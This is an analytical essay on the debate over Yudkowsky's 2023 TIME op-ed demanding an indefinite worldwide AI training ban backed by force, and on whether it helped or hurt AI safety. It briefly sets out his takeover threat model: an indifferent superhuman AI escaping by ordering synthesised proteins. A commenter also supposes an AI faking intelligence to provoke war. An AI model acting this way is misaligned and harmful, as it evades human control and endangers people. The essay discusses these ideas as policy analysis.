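# Did Yudkowsky's TIME "Shut It All Down" op-ed widen the Overton window or discredit AI safety?

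## What the op-ed proposed and how it reached the public

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had spent about twenty years warning about advanced AI. He called on governments to stop the training of large AI systems worldwide and indefinitely, and to be ready to use force against a country that continued. Otherwise, he wrote, the most likely outcome was that everyone on Earth would die.

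People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing grave harm, have argued about the op-ed ever since. Critics, many of them worried about AI themselves, say it was so extreme that people took the whole field less seriously, including its moderates (the credibility objection). Defenders argue that stating a very large demand in a mainstream magazine made strong AI policy easier to discuss (the Overton-window defence). They also argue that Yudkowsky was right to tell the public what he believed, whatever that did to opinion (the honesty defence).

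### Yudkowsky and the six-month letter

TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as a decision theorist who has worked on aligning artificial general intelligence since 2001 and is widely seen as a founder of that field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Aligning it means getting it to pursue what its makers want. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) dates the institute to 2000 and names the investor Peter Thiel and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin among its past donors.

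The op-ed was a reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that came out the same day. The letter asked all AI labs for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories cited this statement, agreed with it, and said that point had already come.

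This was a fairly narrow request. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers were not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. Much of the letter's authority came from its signatories. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced the support of Bengio, the Quebec institute's founder and one of the best-known scientists in AI. *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures in an early story.

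Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium because he thought it understated how bad the situation was and asked for too little. He wrote that the moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed. He did not oppose the moderate demand but told readers it would not save them, a distinction that a reader in a hurry could easily miss.

### The argument

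Yudkowsky begins by saying he is worried about AI smarter than any human, rather than the "human-competitive" intelligence the letter described. He thinks nobody can work out in advance where the critical thresholds are, so a lab might cross one without noticing.

Yudkowsky expects that if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he says explicitly that he does not mean a remote chance. He writes that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, but they would need precision, preparation and new science, and probably a different kind of AI from today's, which consists of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret.

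Yudkowsky expects AI to kill people because it would be indifferent to them. Without that preparation, he argues, the AI will not do what its makers want and will not care about people or any other sentient life. Engineers might one day be able to build such caring into a machine, but they do not know how to now. An indifferent AI could kill humans without hating them, since their bodies contain atoms it can put to other uses. He thinks people could no more win the fight than the eleventh century could beat the twenty-first. He also sketches one way such a system might get off the internet and into the physical world. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them, so an AI could start by ordering the parts for artificial life.

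One commenter immediately objected to that sketch in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that designing such proteins is far harder than the story allows. Another replied that Yudkowsky's case does not depend on any particular story, because something smarter than every human would find a better route than humans can imagine. The reply represents his view fairly, but it also shows how much his argument depends on the assumption that enough intelligence can get around any obstacle.

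Yudkowsky next argues that there would be no second try. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would kill everyone who might have learned from it. He estimates that AI took more than sixty years to reach its current abilities and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or thirty years, whereas the letter asked for six months.

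Yudkowsky says nobody has a plan. OpenAI said it intended to have a future AI do the work of alignment, which he thinks should make any sensible person panic. He says DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all. Many researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because they believe others would carry on if they quit. He wants the rest of humanity to step in and solve that problem for them.

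Yudkowsky doesn't say how many he means by "many". In the same forum thread, an AI developer denied that people in the field think this way. Another commenter noted that surveys of researchers who publish at the leading conferences often produce single-digit percentages for what people in AI safety call p(doom), the probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. A few per cent is alarming for such an outcome, but it is much lower than Yudkowsky's phrase "obvious thing that would happen" implies.

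Most of the piece is argument, but the passage leading into the demands is personal. Yudkowsky quotes an email from his partner about a child, Nina, who lost a tooth on the day the partner read of GPT-4's test scores. He writes that if insiders are privately grieving that a little girl may not grow up, the time for political chess over a six-month moratorium has passed.

### The demands

The letter's signatories had addressed the labs. Yudkowsky addressed governments, and asked them for the following:

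- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He would have liked to spare systems trained only on problems in biology, but would drop even that if it complicated matters.
- The shutdown of all large GPU clusters, the warehouses of specialised chips on which companies train their most powerful models, and of the large training runs already under way.
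- A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. The ceiling would fall over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.
- Immediate agreements between countries, so that the forbidden work does not simply move abroad.
- Tracking of every GPU sold.
- Readiness to use force. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
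- A ranking of dangers, which diplomats should state openly. Preventing extinction by AI would come before preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Yudkowsky added that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and that nobody should present the matter as a contest between nations. The last two items on the list caused most of the controversy, with readers disagreeing over whether they amounted to a call for violence. He published clarifying notes on 30 and 31 March.

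In the second of those notes, Yudkowsky also said that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy. He wrote that people who hear about the danger and think "maybe we should not" deserve to know honestly what stopping would take. He offered no smaller package that he would settle for, which suggests that he did not intend the demands as an opening bid to be negotiated down.

### What the Overton window is

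Some people think a demand that nobody expects to win can still change what politicians are able to do. They usually cite the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme.

The idea of the Overton window comes from Joseph Overton, who was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s, prospective donors wanted to know why they should give to an organisation that could not pass laws rather than to politicians who could. Pulse's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes his answer, a brochure with a cardboard slider. The brochure listed the possible policies on one issue, from the least government intervention to the most, and the slider marked the range that was politically achievable. Overton could then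 tell donors that a think tank helps to move the slider. He called the idea the window of political possibilities, and his colleagues renamed it the Overton window after he died in 2003, as the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) recounts.

According to the Mackinac Center's own explanation of the Overton window, the window usually moves as a society's values and norms slowly change. A brave politician can sometimes shift it by endorsing something outside it, but the think tank calls this rare. Lehman (2009), the centre's president, wrote that social change comes first, then political change, then policy. He later added in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that no single mechanism moves the window, though moving it always involves persuading the public, and that events can speed this up enormously. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made closures and travel bans acceptable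 within weeks.

In the popular version, by contrast, you shift the window by demanding something outrageous, so that a lesser demand looks reasonable beside it. The New Republic traces this reading to a 2010 thriller by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, also called *The Overton Window*, in which a character describes putting "a false extreme at both ends" to make the middle look better. The novel sold 329,000 copies in six months. The New York Times article rejects this reading outright and calls the window a description of how ideas gain and lose acceptance, not a tactic.

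The New Republic complicates that correction. By its account, Overton did have a strategy, which was to argue openly and cogently for a currently "unthinkable" policy rather than ask for small improvements on what politicians already accepted. He never wrote the theory up himself, so it is hard to be certain what he recommended. But even in this account, he wants the unthinkable policy and hopes argument will make it acceptable, whereas Beck's schemer uses an extreme proposal as a decoy to get a compromise. Yudkowsky's op-ed clearly argues for the policy he wants. It might still have made milder proposals look moderate, since that effect, if it exists, does not depend on his intent.

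### The first days

TIME reportedly invited the op-ed, but this is known only second-hand, from a forum commenter who relayed what a TIME staff writer had said.

Some early readers thought the op-ed was having an effect. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, a commenter reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had begun following Yudkowsky on Twitter. Another sent the article to four friends who had no connection with effective altruism or AI work, and all four came away favouring a slowdown or more safeguards. Two of them also found it overwrought and felt that steps were missing, one because it was unclear why an AI would want anybody's atoms. Four friends of one forum member are very weak evidence, but their reactions suggest that a reader can dislike the tone and still accept part of the message.

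The op-ed's most public moment came in the White House briefing room on Thursday 30 March, one day after it was published. That is the date on the transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), and it fits Jean-Pierre's description of the open letter as having come out "yesterday". Asher and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* both give the day as Friday, which would be 31 March.

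Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked about the letter and whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House had released the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way. Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She returned to the process and the blueprint, said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and, after more laughter, thanked him for the drama.

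Defenders of the op-ed cite this exchange as evidence of its reach, since within a day of publication a reporter asked the president's spokeswoman about Yudkowsky's prediction on camera. Critics cite the laughter, which Mediaite made its headline. One forum commenter remarked on both, noting that the article had reached the White House and comparing the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which nobody takes scientists seriously when they warn of a comet.

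The exchange is weak evidence for either side. Doocy had already raised the letter, so AI risk would have come up that afternoon without Yudkowsky. The op-ed added extinction and the word "indefinite" to his questions. People laughed at a deadpan question, but a transcript cannot show how much they were laughing at the claim and how much at Doocy. He did not name Yudkowsky or mention airstrikes. His follow-up was about whether AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on that.

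## How the op-ed could have damaged credibility

People who say the op-ed discredited AI safety have at least five harms in mind, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. The airstrike sentence may have distracted readers from the argument. Yudkowsky may have sounded absurdly certain of doom. People who already disliked him may have held his views against his more moderate colleagues. The warning may look false if years pass without a disaster, and the rhetoric may push someone to violence.

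### The airstrike sentence

Peter Doocy didn't mention the airstrikes in his questions at the White House, but coverage elsewhere focused on them. Yudkowsky had proposed conventional strikes and accepted the risk of nuclear retaliation. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* left readers with the false idea that he wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept doing the research.

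People who knew the subject well made similar mistakes. A commenter on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, accused him of calling for nuclear strikes, then reread the piece and withdrew the claim, but still thought he came dangerously close to hoping for war. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (jacquesthibs, 2023), David Mathers reworded a comment after Daniel_Eth pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted a policy for certain circumstances, not a strike now. Another user, justsaying, became more critical on further thought, having first objected to bombing datacenters in nuclear-armed countries and then probably opposing it in weaker countries too.

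Even people who had read the piece carefully disagreed about whether it was "a call for violence". Rob Bensinger of MIRI described the proposal as international treaties "with teeth". Mathers replied that this phrase obscured Yudkowsky's proposal to strike any country that built large clusters, whether or not it had signed a treaty. Daniel_Eth compared the proposal to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that a state that never joined the convention and flagrantly ignored it could still expect members to retaliate, possibly with force. He thought governments would try diplomacy and then sanctions before an airstrike, and might never need one.

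The history of nuclear non-proliferation supports the defenders, but less than they wanted. Another user in the thread, JWS, cited Israel's strikes on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to war. But a user called Jason pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A forum commenter who approved of the 1981 strike added that no treaty had authorised it, and knew of none that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked anyone. The critics were therefore right that Yudkowsky was proposing preventive war and that this goes beyond ordinary treaty enforcement.

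Yudkowsky conceded some of this in his clarifying notes. He agreed that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He wrote that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. In his view, anyone who passes a law accepts that people who defy it may go to jail, and anyone who wants an effective treaty may have to accept sanctions or a war. He had said this openly so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty wasn't worth it. But he denied that he had called for violence in the ordinary sense of the word. He argued that people who say they oppose violence don't usually mean that they would abolish taxation, and that lawful force really differs from unlawful force, even when the law is bad.

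He also said he had been so explicit about nuclear powers because he thought unclear threats had helped start both world wars. In his view, a coalition that would strike a datacenter should make sure everyone knew it in advance.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky added that TIME had given him one day to write the piece. He said he had mentioned the airstrike partly because he expected critics would otherwise say he had forgotten that somebody would have to enforce his treaty. He also accused opponents of fabricating the phrase "bombing datacenters", which seems too strong, since an airstrike is a bombing. But the phrase does leave out that states would carry out the strike, on behalf of a coalition, after diplomacy had failed.

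Devin Kalish, who mostly defended the op-ed in the forum thread, thought critics were neglecting its biggest gap. Yudkowsky relies heavily on the distinction between legitimate force and other force, but it is hard to say when force between countries becomes legitimate. Kalish asked whether NATO could lawfully threaten China if it adopted the treaty, and whether both could threaten Russia if China then joined. He wanted Yudkowsky to say how many countries would have to agree, but admitted that nearly everybody is confused about this.

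The misquotations certainly made matters worse. Yudkowsky could correct them, but an accurate summary would still have alarmed many readers because it would have included a willingness to attack a nuclear-armed country over a computing facility.

### Near-certainty and the price of enforcement

How reasonable the proposal looks depends largely on how likely one thinks doom is. In the forum thread, titotal called the measures entirely appropriate for somebody who puts extinction near 100%, but thought that figure absurdly high. titotal also expected the proposals to get everyone else in the field labelled "luddites and fearmongerers". justsaying called the plan insane for anyone with a p(doom) below 20%. RobertM replied that it could make sense at 10 or 20%, and told titotal to do the calculation.

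Nobody in that exchange did so in full, but the sum is simple. Let *p* be p(doom) if nothing changes, *r* the share of that risk which enforcement would remove, and *q* the probability of nuclear war that enforcement would add. Let *A* be the number of people an AI catastrophe would kill and *W* the number a nuclear war would kill. Counting only deaths, enforcement pays if

*p* × *r* × *A* > *q* × *W*

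Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and a nuclear war would kill half of them. Suppose also that enforcement would cut the AI risk by a fifth and raise the risk of nuclear war by five percentage points. These figures, invented for illustration, give the following results.

| p(doom) | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths added | Largest added war risk worth accepting |
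|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 million | 200 million | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 160 million | 200 million | 4 points |
| 90% | 1.44 billion | 200 million | 36 points |

At 90%, enforcement prevents about seven times as many deaths as it causes, and Yudkowsky's demands follow almost automatically. At 1%, it causes more than twelve times as many deaths as it prevents, and they look deranged. At 10%, the two death tolls are close enough that a small change in the assumptions would reverse the result, which may be why titotal and RobertM could not settle the matter.

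The op-ed did little to move a reader from one row to another, because Yudkowsky stated his conclusion with great confidence but could only sketch his reasons in a short magazine piece. Most insiders were not in the bottom row. Linch, a forum user who often talked to people at OpenAI and DeepMind, said the estimates he heard there ran from 0.1% to 10%. A reader who started near 1% and was not persuaded would have good reason to think that Yudkowsky was gambling with millions of lives.

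Counting deaths also leaves out that people might rebuild after a nuclear war, whereas extinction would be permanent. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will therefore accept more war risk than the table allows. Bensinger thought even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. A LessWrong commenter objected that people in this debate were treating nuclear war as a reset button. A war fought over alignment would make later cooperation harder, and survivors might come to hate the word "alignment" more than people now hate "eugenics".

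The answer also depends heavily on *r*, the share of the risk that enforcement removes. Even at a p(doom) of 90%, enforcement that removes only 2% of the risk prevents 144 million expected deaths but causes 200 million, so a reader could fully share Yudkowsky's fears and still reject his policy.

titotal made roughly that case in a separate forum post, arguing that threats against nuclear-armed countries would fail. Suppose Xi Jinping decided that AI was an existential threat and told the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see Silicon Valley's datacenters bombed. titotal put the chance of American compliance below 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff, and would fear that giving in would invite further ultimatums from China and from everybody else. They would probably speed up AI research and hide the datacenters. When the deadline came, China would have to back down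 or risk a nuclear war, and in neither case would the danger from AI have fallen.

titotal knew that Yudkowsky had a coalition in mind but thought that a nuclear-armed country outside it would respond in the same way. A world frightened enough to form the coalition would also have better tools. It could cut off a holdout's chips and internet access, and pour trillions of dollars into alignment research. Since those efforts would themselves lower p(doom), the case for risking war would be weaker in exactly the world where governments were willing to do it. titotal also worried that a hostile AI could fake intelligence about hidden clusters and provoke the war itself.

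The argument is strongest when a great power refuses to join. It is weaker in the case Yudkowsky later used, in which the United States and China together warn North Korea to close a secret datacenter. North Korea would then face both its main adversary and its main protector, so it would have less reason to suspect a bluff. Greg_Colbourn, another commenter in the thread, expected China to join once it understood the danger, because its leaders "aren't suicidal". So the policy might work if the great powers already agreed, but the op-ed could do little to reassure readers who doubted they ever would.

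titotal did not hold the article against its author, given what he believed, and objected only to the belief and to the policy. But a magazine reader who had never heard of p(doom) would have found it difficult to separate them.

### An unpopular messenger

The same proposal might have been better received if somebody else had made it. jacquesthibs, who shared the op-ed on the forum, feared that it would fail and damage the field's credibility, making it harder to work with people who were sympathetic to alignment but wanted AI to improve the world. When another user, lilly, said the reaction on Twitter seemed fine, he replied with links to nineteen critical tweets. lilly still thought the hostile replies were a minority. A day later, jacquesthibs was more hopeful and saw a path to much more investment in alignment.

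Some of the hostility within machine learning predated the op-ed. A LessWrong commenter who disagreed with Yudkowsky's technical views said that many people in the field "truly hate" anything associated with him, MIRI or LessWrong. He attributed this partly to Yudkowsky telling people that their life's work could kill everyone, and partly to technical arguments that researchers had examined and found weak. A defender replied that most hatred on the internet is performative and would disappear if the people met in person. Another commenter reported that people at a leading AI lab considered Yudkowsky an unhinged lunatic, which made one reader fear that he had ruined the prospects of everyone working on alignment. The report is hearsay about unnamed people, but it is believable. Hostility inside a lab matters more than hostility on Twitter because safety researchers need the labs' cooperation.

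This would hurt the moderates, though, only if people grouped them with Yudkowsky. A forum user called ThomasW doubted that they would. He argued that so many people were now worried about AI that their credibility would vary widely, and the op-ed could damage Yudkowsky's without harming everyone else's. His examples were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, along with Gary Marcus, Elon Musk and Yuval Noah Harari. He wrote that one bad article might have done more harm when there had been only a few major news articles on the subject.

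Forum users also disagreed about whether the article could harm effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible that the forum is named after. Wil Perkins advised against showing the article to outsiders, in case it put them off the movement. lilly pointed out that TIME's print edition had 1.6 million readers and that the article did not mention "effective altruism".

ThomasW's reply is more convincing about the general public than about AI engineers. Most readers of TIME did not know which institutes and forums Yudkowsky belonged to, and so could not blame them, but engineers often did know. Any damage by association would therefore have been mainly to the industry's opinion of people close to him, such as MIRI's staff and LessWrong's regular users.

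### Crying wolf

Brian Tomasik thought the op-ed could help slow AI down by worrying the public and governments, but in the thread he also described a "boy who cried wolf" problem. If AI kept improving and nothing terrible happened for a few years, people would conclude that the doomsayers had overreacted, and the next alarm would be harder to raise. titotal likewise expected the reputational damage to grow if decades went by "with no apocalypse in sight".

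Yudkowsky gave no year in the op-ed. He predicted what would happen if somebody built superhuman AI under present conditions, so the prediction is untested until somebody does. But readers rarely remember the conditions attached to a prediction. The story of Nina's tooth also suggested a deadline, because a child of that age grows up within about a dozen years. And since the piece appeared two weeks after GPT-4, many readers could have thought he was afraid of chatbots. One LessWrong commenter wished he had made clear that he had held the same view for years and was worried because nobody knew when AGI would come.

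Tomasik did not discuss the opposite possibility, that years may pass without a catastrophe while new systems make the warning easier to believe. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. He writes that in 2024 people would have dismissed as fantasy the idea that an AI could take down the American power grid. A false alarm damages credibility most when the danger seems to be receding, but AI systems have become more capable each year.

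### The attacks of 2026

Some people raised the danger of terrorism within days of the op-ed. A LessWrong commenter who thought violence usually fails wrote that it might still be rational for someone who strongly believed in doom and expected it soon. Yudkowsky was worried too, but he blamed his critics, writing in his notes that calling a treaty "violence" could encourage actual terrorism.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a report that a man from the protest group Stop AI had expressed interest in harming OpenAI employees. Nobody was hurt. The forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* includes a statement from activists who had found the man's home unlocked and empty. They knew of no specific threat but had warned the security teams of the major AI companies.

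On 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that somebody also fired a gun at the house within the next three days, but the authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI.

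Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges. At a court appearance in July, the judge scheduled the preliminary hearing and more details emerged about Moreno-Gama's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Court documents give some evidence of a motive. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) describes an anti-AI document that investigators connected to him. The evidence about his reading is weaker. It comes from Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a polemic against the movement, which states that four months before the attack he recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares. The polemic also attributes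 to him six "community roles" in PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. PauseAI replied that he had joined its open Discord server but had no role in the organisation and had attended no events. Both statements could be true, since a "role" on Discord can be just an account label.

None of these reports connects him with the TIME op-ed, which was three years old by then. If Yudkowsky's writing influenced him at all, it was more likely the book.

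Some people blamed the rhetoric in general. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI doom, said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that when prominent figures like Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone is driven to extremes. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman also asked people to tone it down, but Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted that he had used such language himself for a decade. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. If talk of extinction causes attacks, the heads of the AI companies share the blame, though Weiss-Blatt could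 fairly answer that Altman never told people they were certain to die.

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. *You can't trust violence*, a post by someone who had phoned AI companies to warn them during the 2025 scare, rejects private violence but defends the op-ed. It argues that it would be hard to find a more legitimate use of state force than preventing everyone's death.

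In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky responds mostly by arguing that private violence cannot work. He says a ban on superhuman AI has to hold everywhere, because a system built in Iceland would kill people in California. If somebody removed one executive or ruined one company, he argues, rivals would buy the chips and carry on. He says leaders of the movement have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and that they do ask. But he rejects the idea that people should stop discussing a danger because an unstable listener might react badly.

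Yudkowsky had compared violence meant to stop AI to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. One reader replied that this did not address how an attacker would think, because nobody believes that puppies cause cancer, whereas Altman does help advance AI. A frightened person might think that getting rid of him would at least delay it. Yudkowsky's answer is that the delay would be very short, since other researchers would find the same advances a few months later.

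He accepts that the attack hurt his side. Opponents could use the firebombing against the movement without showing that the suspect had read the op-ed, and the best-known sentence written by the movement's most prominent figure was about destroying datacenters.

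## How the op-ed could have widened the debate, and the critics' answers

People who defend the op-ed often mix the argument that it widened the Overton window with the argument that Yudkowsky was obliged to say what he believed. Evidence about the op-ed's effects could refute the first argument but has little bearing on the second, because someone who thinks he was obliged to speak can accept every harm the critics describe and still think he was right to do so.

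### The honesty defence

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, defended the op-ed as honest in a LessWrong discussion. Another user, dxu, had suggested that Yudkowsky expected doom by default and was gambling that doing something out of character would change the odds. Salamon disagreed. She thought he was simply telling people nearly all the truth he could about something they cared about, now that so much supposedly clever strategy had "turned out stupid". A commenter who linked to a prediction market on the op-ed wrote that publishing it might be worth it for honesty's sake, even if it proved to be bad strategy.

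The defence is stronger if insiders had kept the public uninformed, as one LessWrong user argued they had. Researchers had debated for years whether AI might kill everyone, but most of the public and most world leaders didn't know about the debate, and many organisations had chosen not to explain it to them. The user didn't think anyone had exactly lied, but wrote, "I think the world was deceived", and saw the careful wording of the six-month letter as another example. Readers needed to know about the dispute before they could judge it, even if they might well reject Yudkowsky's conclusion.

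That exaggerates how secret the subject was. One person replied with a long list of counterexamples, including the press attention Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew to AI risk in 2014, Barack Obama's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with WIRED in 2016, and Musk's warning to a meeting of US governors in 2017. But the same person agreed that many people in effective altruism and around LessWrong, including at MIRI, had deliberately tried to keep AI risk from becoming a prominent political issue. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise describes a movement that historically worked behind the scenes. Some of this has a more innocent explanation. Another commenter doubted that newspapers or broadcasters would have carried such warnings before ChatGPT, and thought the letter's organisers had toned it down to win signatures from people who disagreed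 about many things.

A sincere article can also mislead its readers. A critic who worked full-time on AI risk objected that nobody has arguments rigorous enough to justify predicting everyone's death without stating any uncertainty. The same critic disliked that Yudkowsky presented the passage about Nina's tooth as "the insider conversation", when it came from the partner of one insider, whose views lie at the far end of the range. A magazine reader had no way of knowing that. A defender answered that he had felt the same about his own daughter for two years. He also guessed that most of the people building AGI put the chance of catastrophe above about 5%, so the passage probably made readers' beliefs more accurate, but he conceded that Yudkowsky should have added some uncertainty. Honesty is a good defence of what Yudkowsky said about his own beliefs, but a weaker defence of what he implied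 about other people's.

A writer can leave things out and still be honest. One blogger who shares most of Yudkowsky's fears would have asked for the same international ban but left out the two sentences that critics quoted most, which would have made the article less stark. Yudkowsky could reply that it is misleading to ask for a ban while hiding what it takes to enforce one. He would have a point, but he could have told readers that the treaty needed force behind it without saying that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a nuclear exchange.

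### How an extreme demand might spread

People who defend the op-ed on Overton-window grounds rarely explain how it would have widened the debate, but their comments suggest a sequence. When a mainstream magazine prints an extreme demand, the subject becomes respectable and smaller demands look moderate by comparison. Well-known commentators then restate the worry in gentler terms, and people who had privately agreed realise they can say so.

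Some readers were impressed that TIME published the op-ed. A LessWrong user thought that in 2010 the magazine would at best have interviewed Yudkowsky as a curiosity, and feared that its editors had only begun to treat his view as open to discussion "last month". Another was less impressed because the piece ran under TIME Ideas, which he thought was vetted less than a popular Substack blog. Others replied that TIME had apparently commissioned an illustration for it and listed it among the editor's picks. MIRI reported in a January 2024 strategy update that the op-ed was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week.

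But if the window was already opening, that would also explain why TIME wanted the piece, and the op-ed would be more a sign of the shift than its cause. When the article appeared, a LessWrong user called Raemon, who liked it, wrote that what it seemed possible to talk about had changed significantly over the previous few weeks. Another commenter dated the opening to ChatGPT and especially to GPT-4. Even MIRI, which had every reason to credit its founder, wrote in the same update that developments such as ChatGPT's release seemed to have shifted the window, and that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio seemed pivotal. It mentioned the op-ed as a case where people had been more receptive than it expected.

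The op-ed could have made smaller demands seem moderate by comparison. A six-month pause sounds drastic by itself, but next to an indefinite worldwide ban it sounds like a modest precaution. One supporter argued that nobody widens the Overton window dramatically in under five years by "arguing incrementally inside of it". He thought Yudkowsky should refuse to moderate his proposal at all if he believed nothing less radical would work. dxu expected the op-ed to matter but couldn't tell in which direction, and compared it to throwing "a gigantic rock through the Overton window". He was mildly annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams, whose jobs he thought would get harder.

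The op-ed would make the jobs of more moderate AI safety advocates harder if the public grouped them with Yudkowsky instead of finding them reasonable by comparison. People may remember only that those who worry about AI want to bomb datacenters, and assume that the next person to propose a treaty wants the same. One commenter imagined researchers showing that a future model would murder people in a simulation, and the public taking little notice because it had already decided that alignment researchers were crackpots.

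Yudkowsky made this worse by asking for the tracking of GPU sales and a ceiling on computing power in the same paragraph as the airstrike. A government could adopt either measure at home without threatening anybody, but an opponent can now describe it as the first step in Yudkowsky's plan. The blogger who would have cut the two sentences had a similar fear, because he thought some people were trying to shut down all frank talk about AI risk by accusing the speaker of wanting to bomb things.

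A defender on LessWrong claimed that commentators like Ezra Klein, the New York Times columnist, were turning Yudkowsky's position into "more palatable takes". If so, this could matter a great deal, since 39.6% of the 150 Biden transition officials with Twitter accounts in 2021 followed Klein, according to figures quoted in the same discussion. But the person who quoted them was arguing that Klein and others had been discussing AI risk for some time, so his interest is hard to credit to the op-ed. Commentators can also make a position less palatable, as VICE did with its false claim about nuclear threats.

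The last step in the sequence, in which private agreement becomes public, may be the most plausible. Raemon thought a better letter than the six-month one was possible, but he planned to sign it anyway because open letters show people what others think. He also wanted a letter in which AI companies and governments would promise to stop if enough of the others did. An article like Yudkowsky's could help in the same way, by showing a worried researcher that someone had already said something far more alarming in public and survived it. But it could also keep a researcher who favours a modest slowdown quiet for longer, if speaking up means explaining that she doesn't support airstrikes.

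dxu raised one more danger, that AI alignment would become a partisan issue. He wasn't sure this would be bad, since global warming is fiercely political and has still led to at least token efforts to cut emissions. But Yudkowsky's ban would have to last for decades and survive many changes of government, so a token effort would not be enough.

### MIRI chooses to stay blunt

MIRI saw these objections and continued. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, MIRI said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the window and save up credibility. She replied that many other organisations were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences had grown numb to ordinary political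 language and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. Most importantly, she believed that only the full message could motivate measures as large as MIRI wanted.

She accepted that people might take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term, but expected it to keep a reputation for candor. MIRI also wanted a more varied public face and was looking for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, though the reason it gave was his limited time and energy, not his unpopularity.

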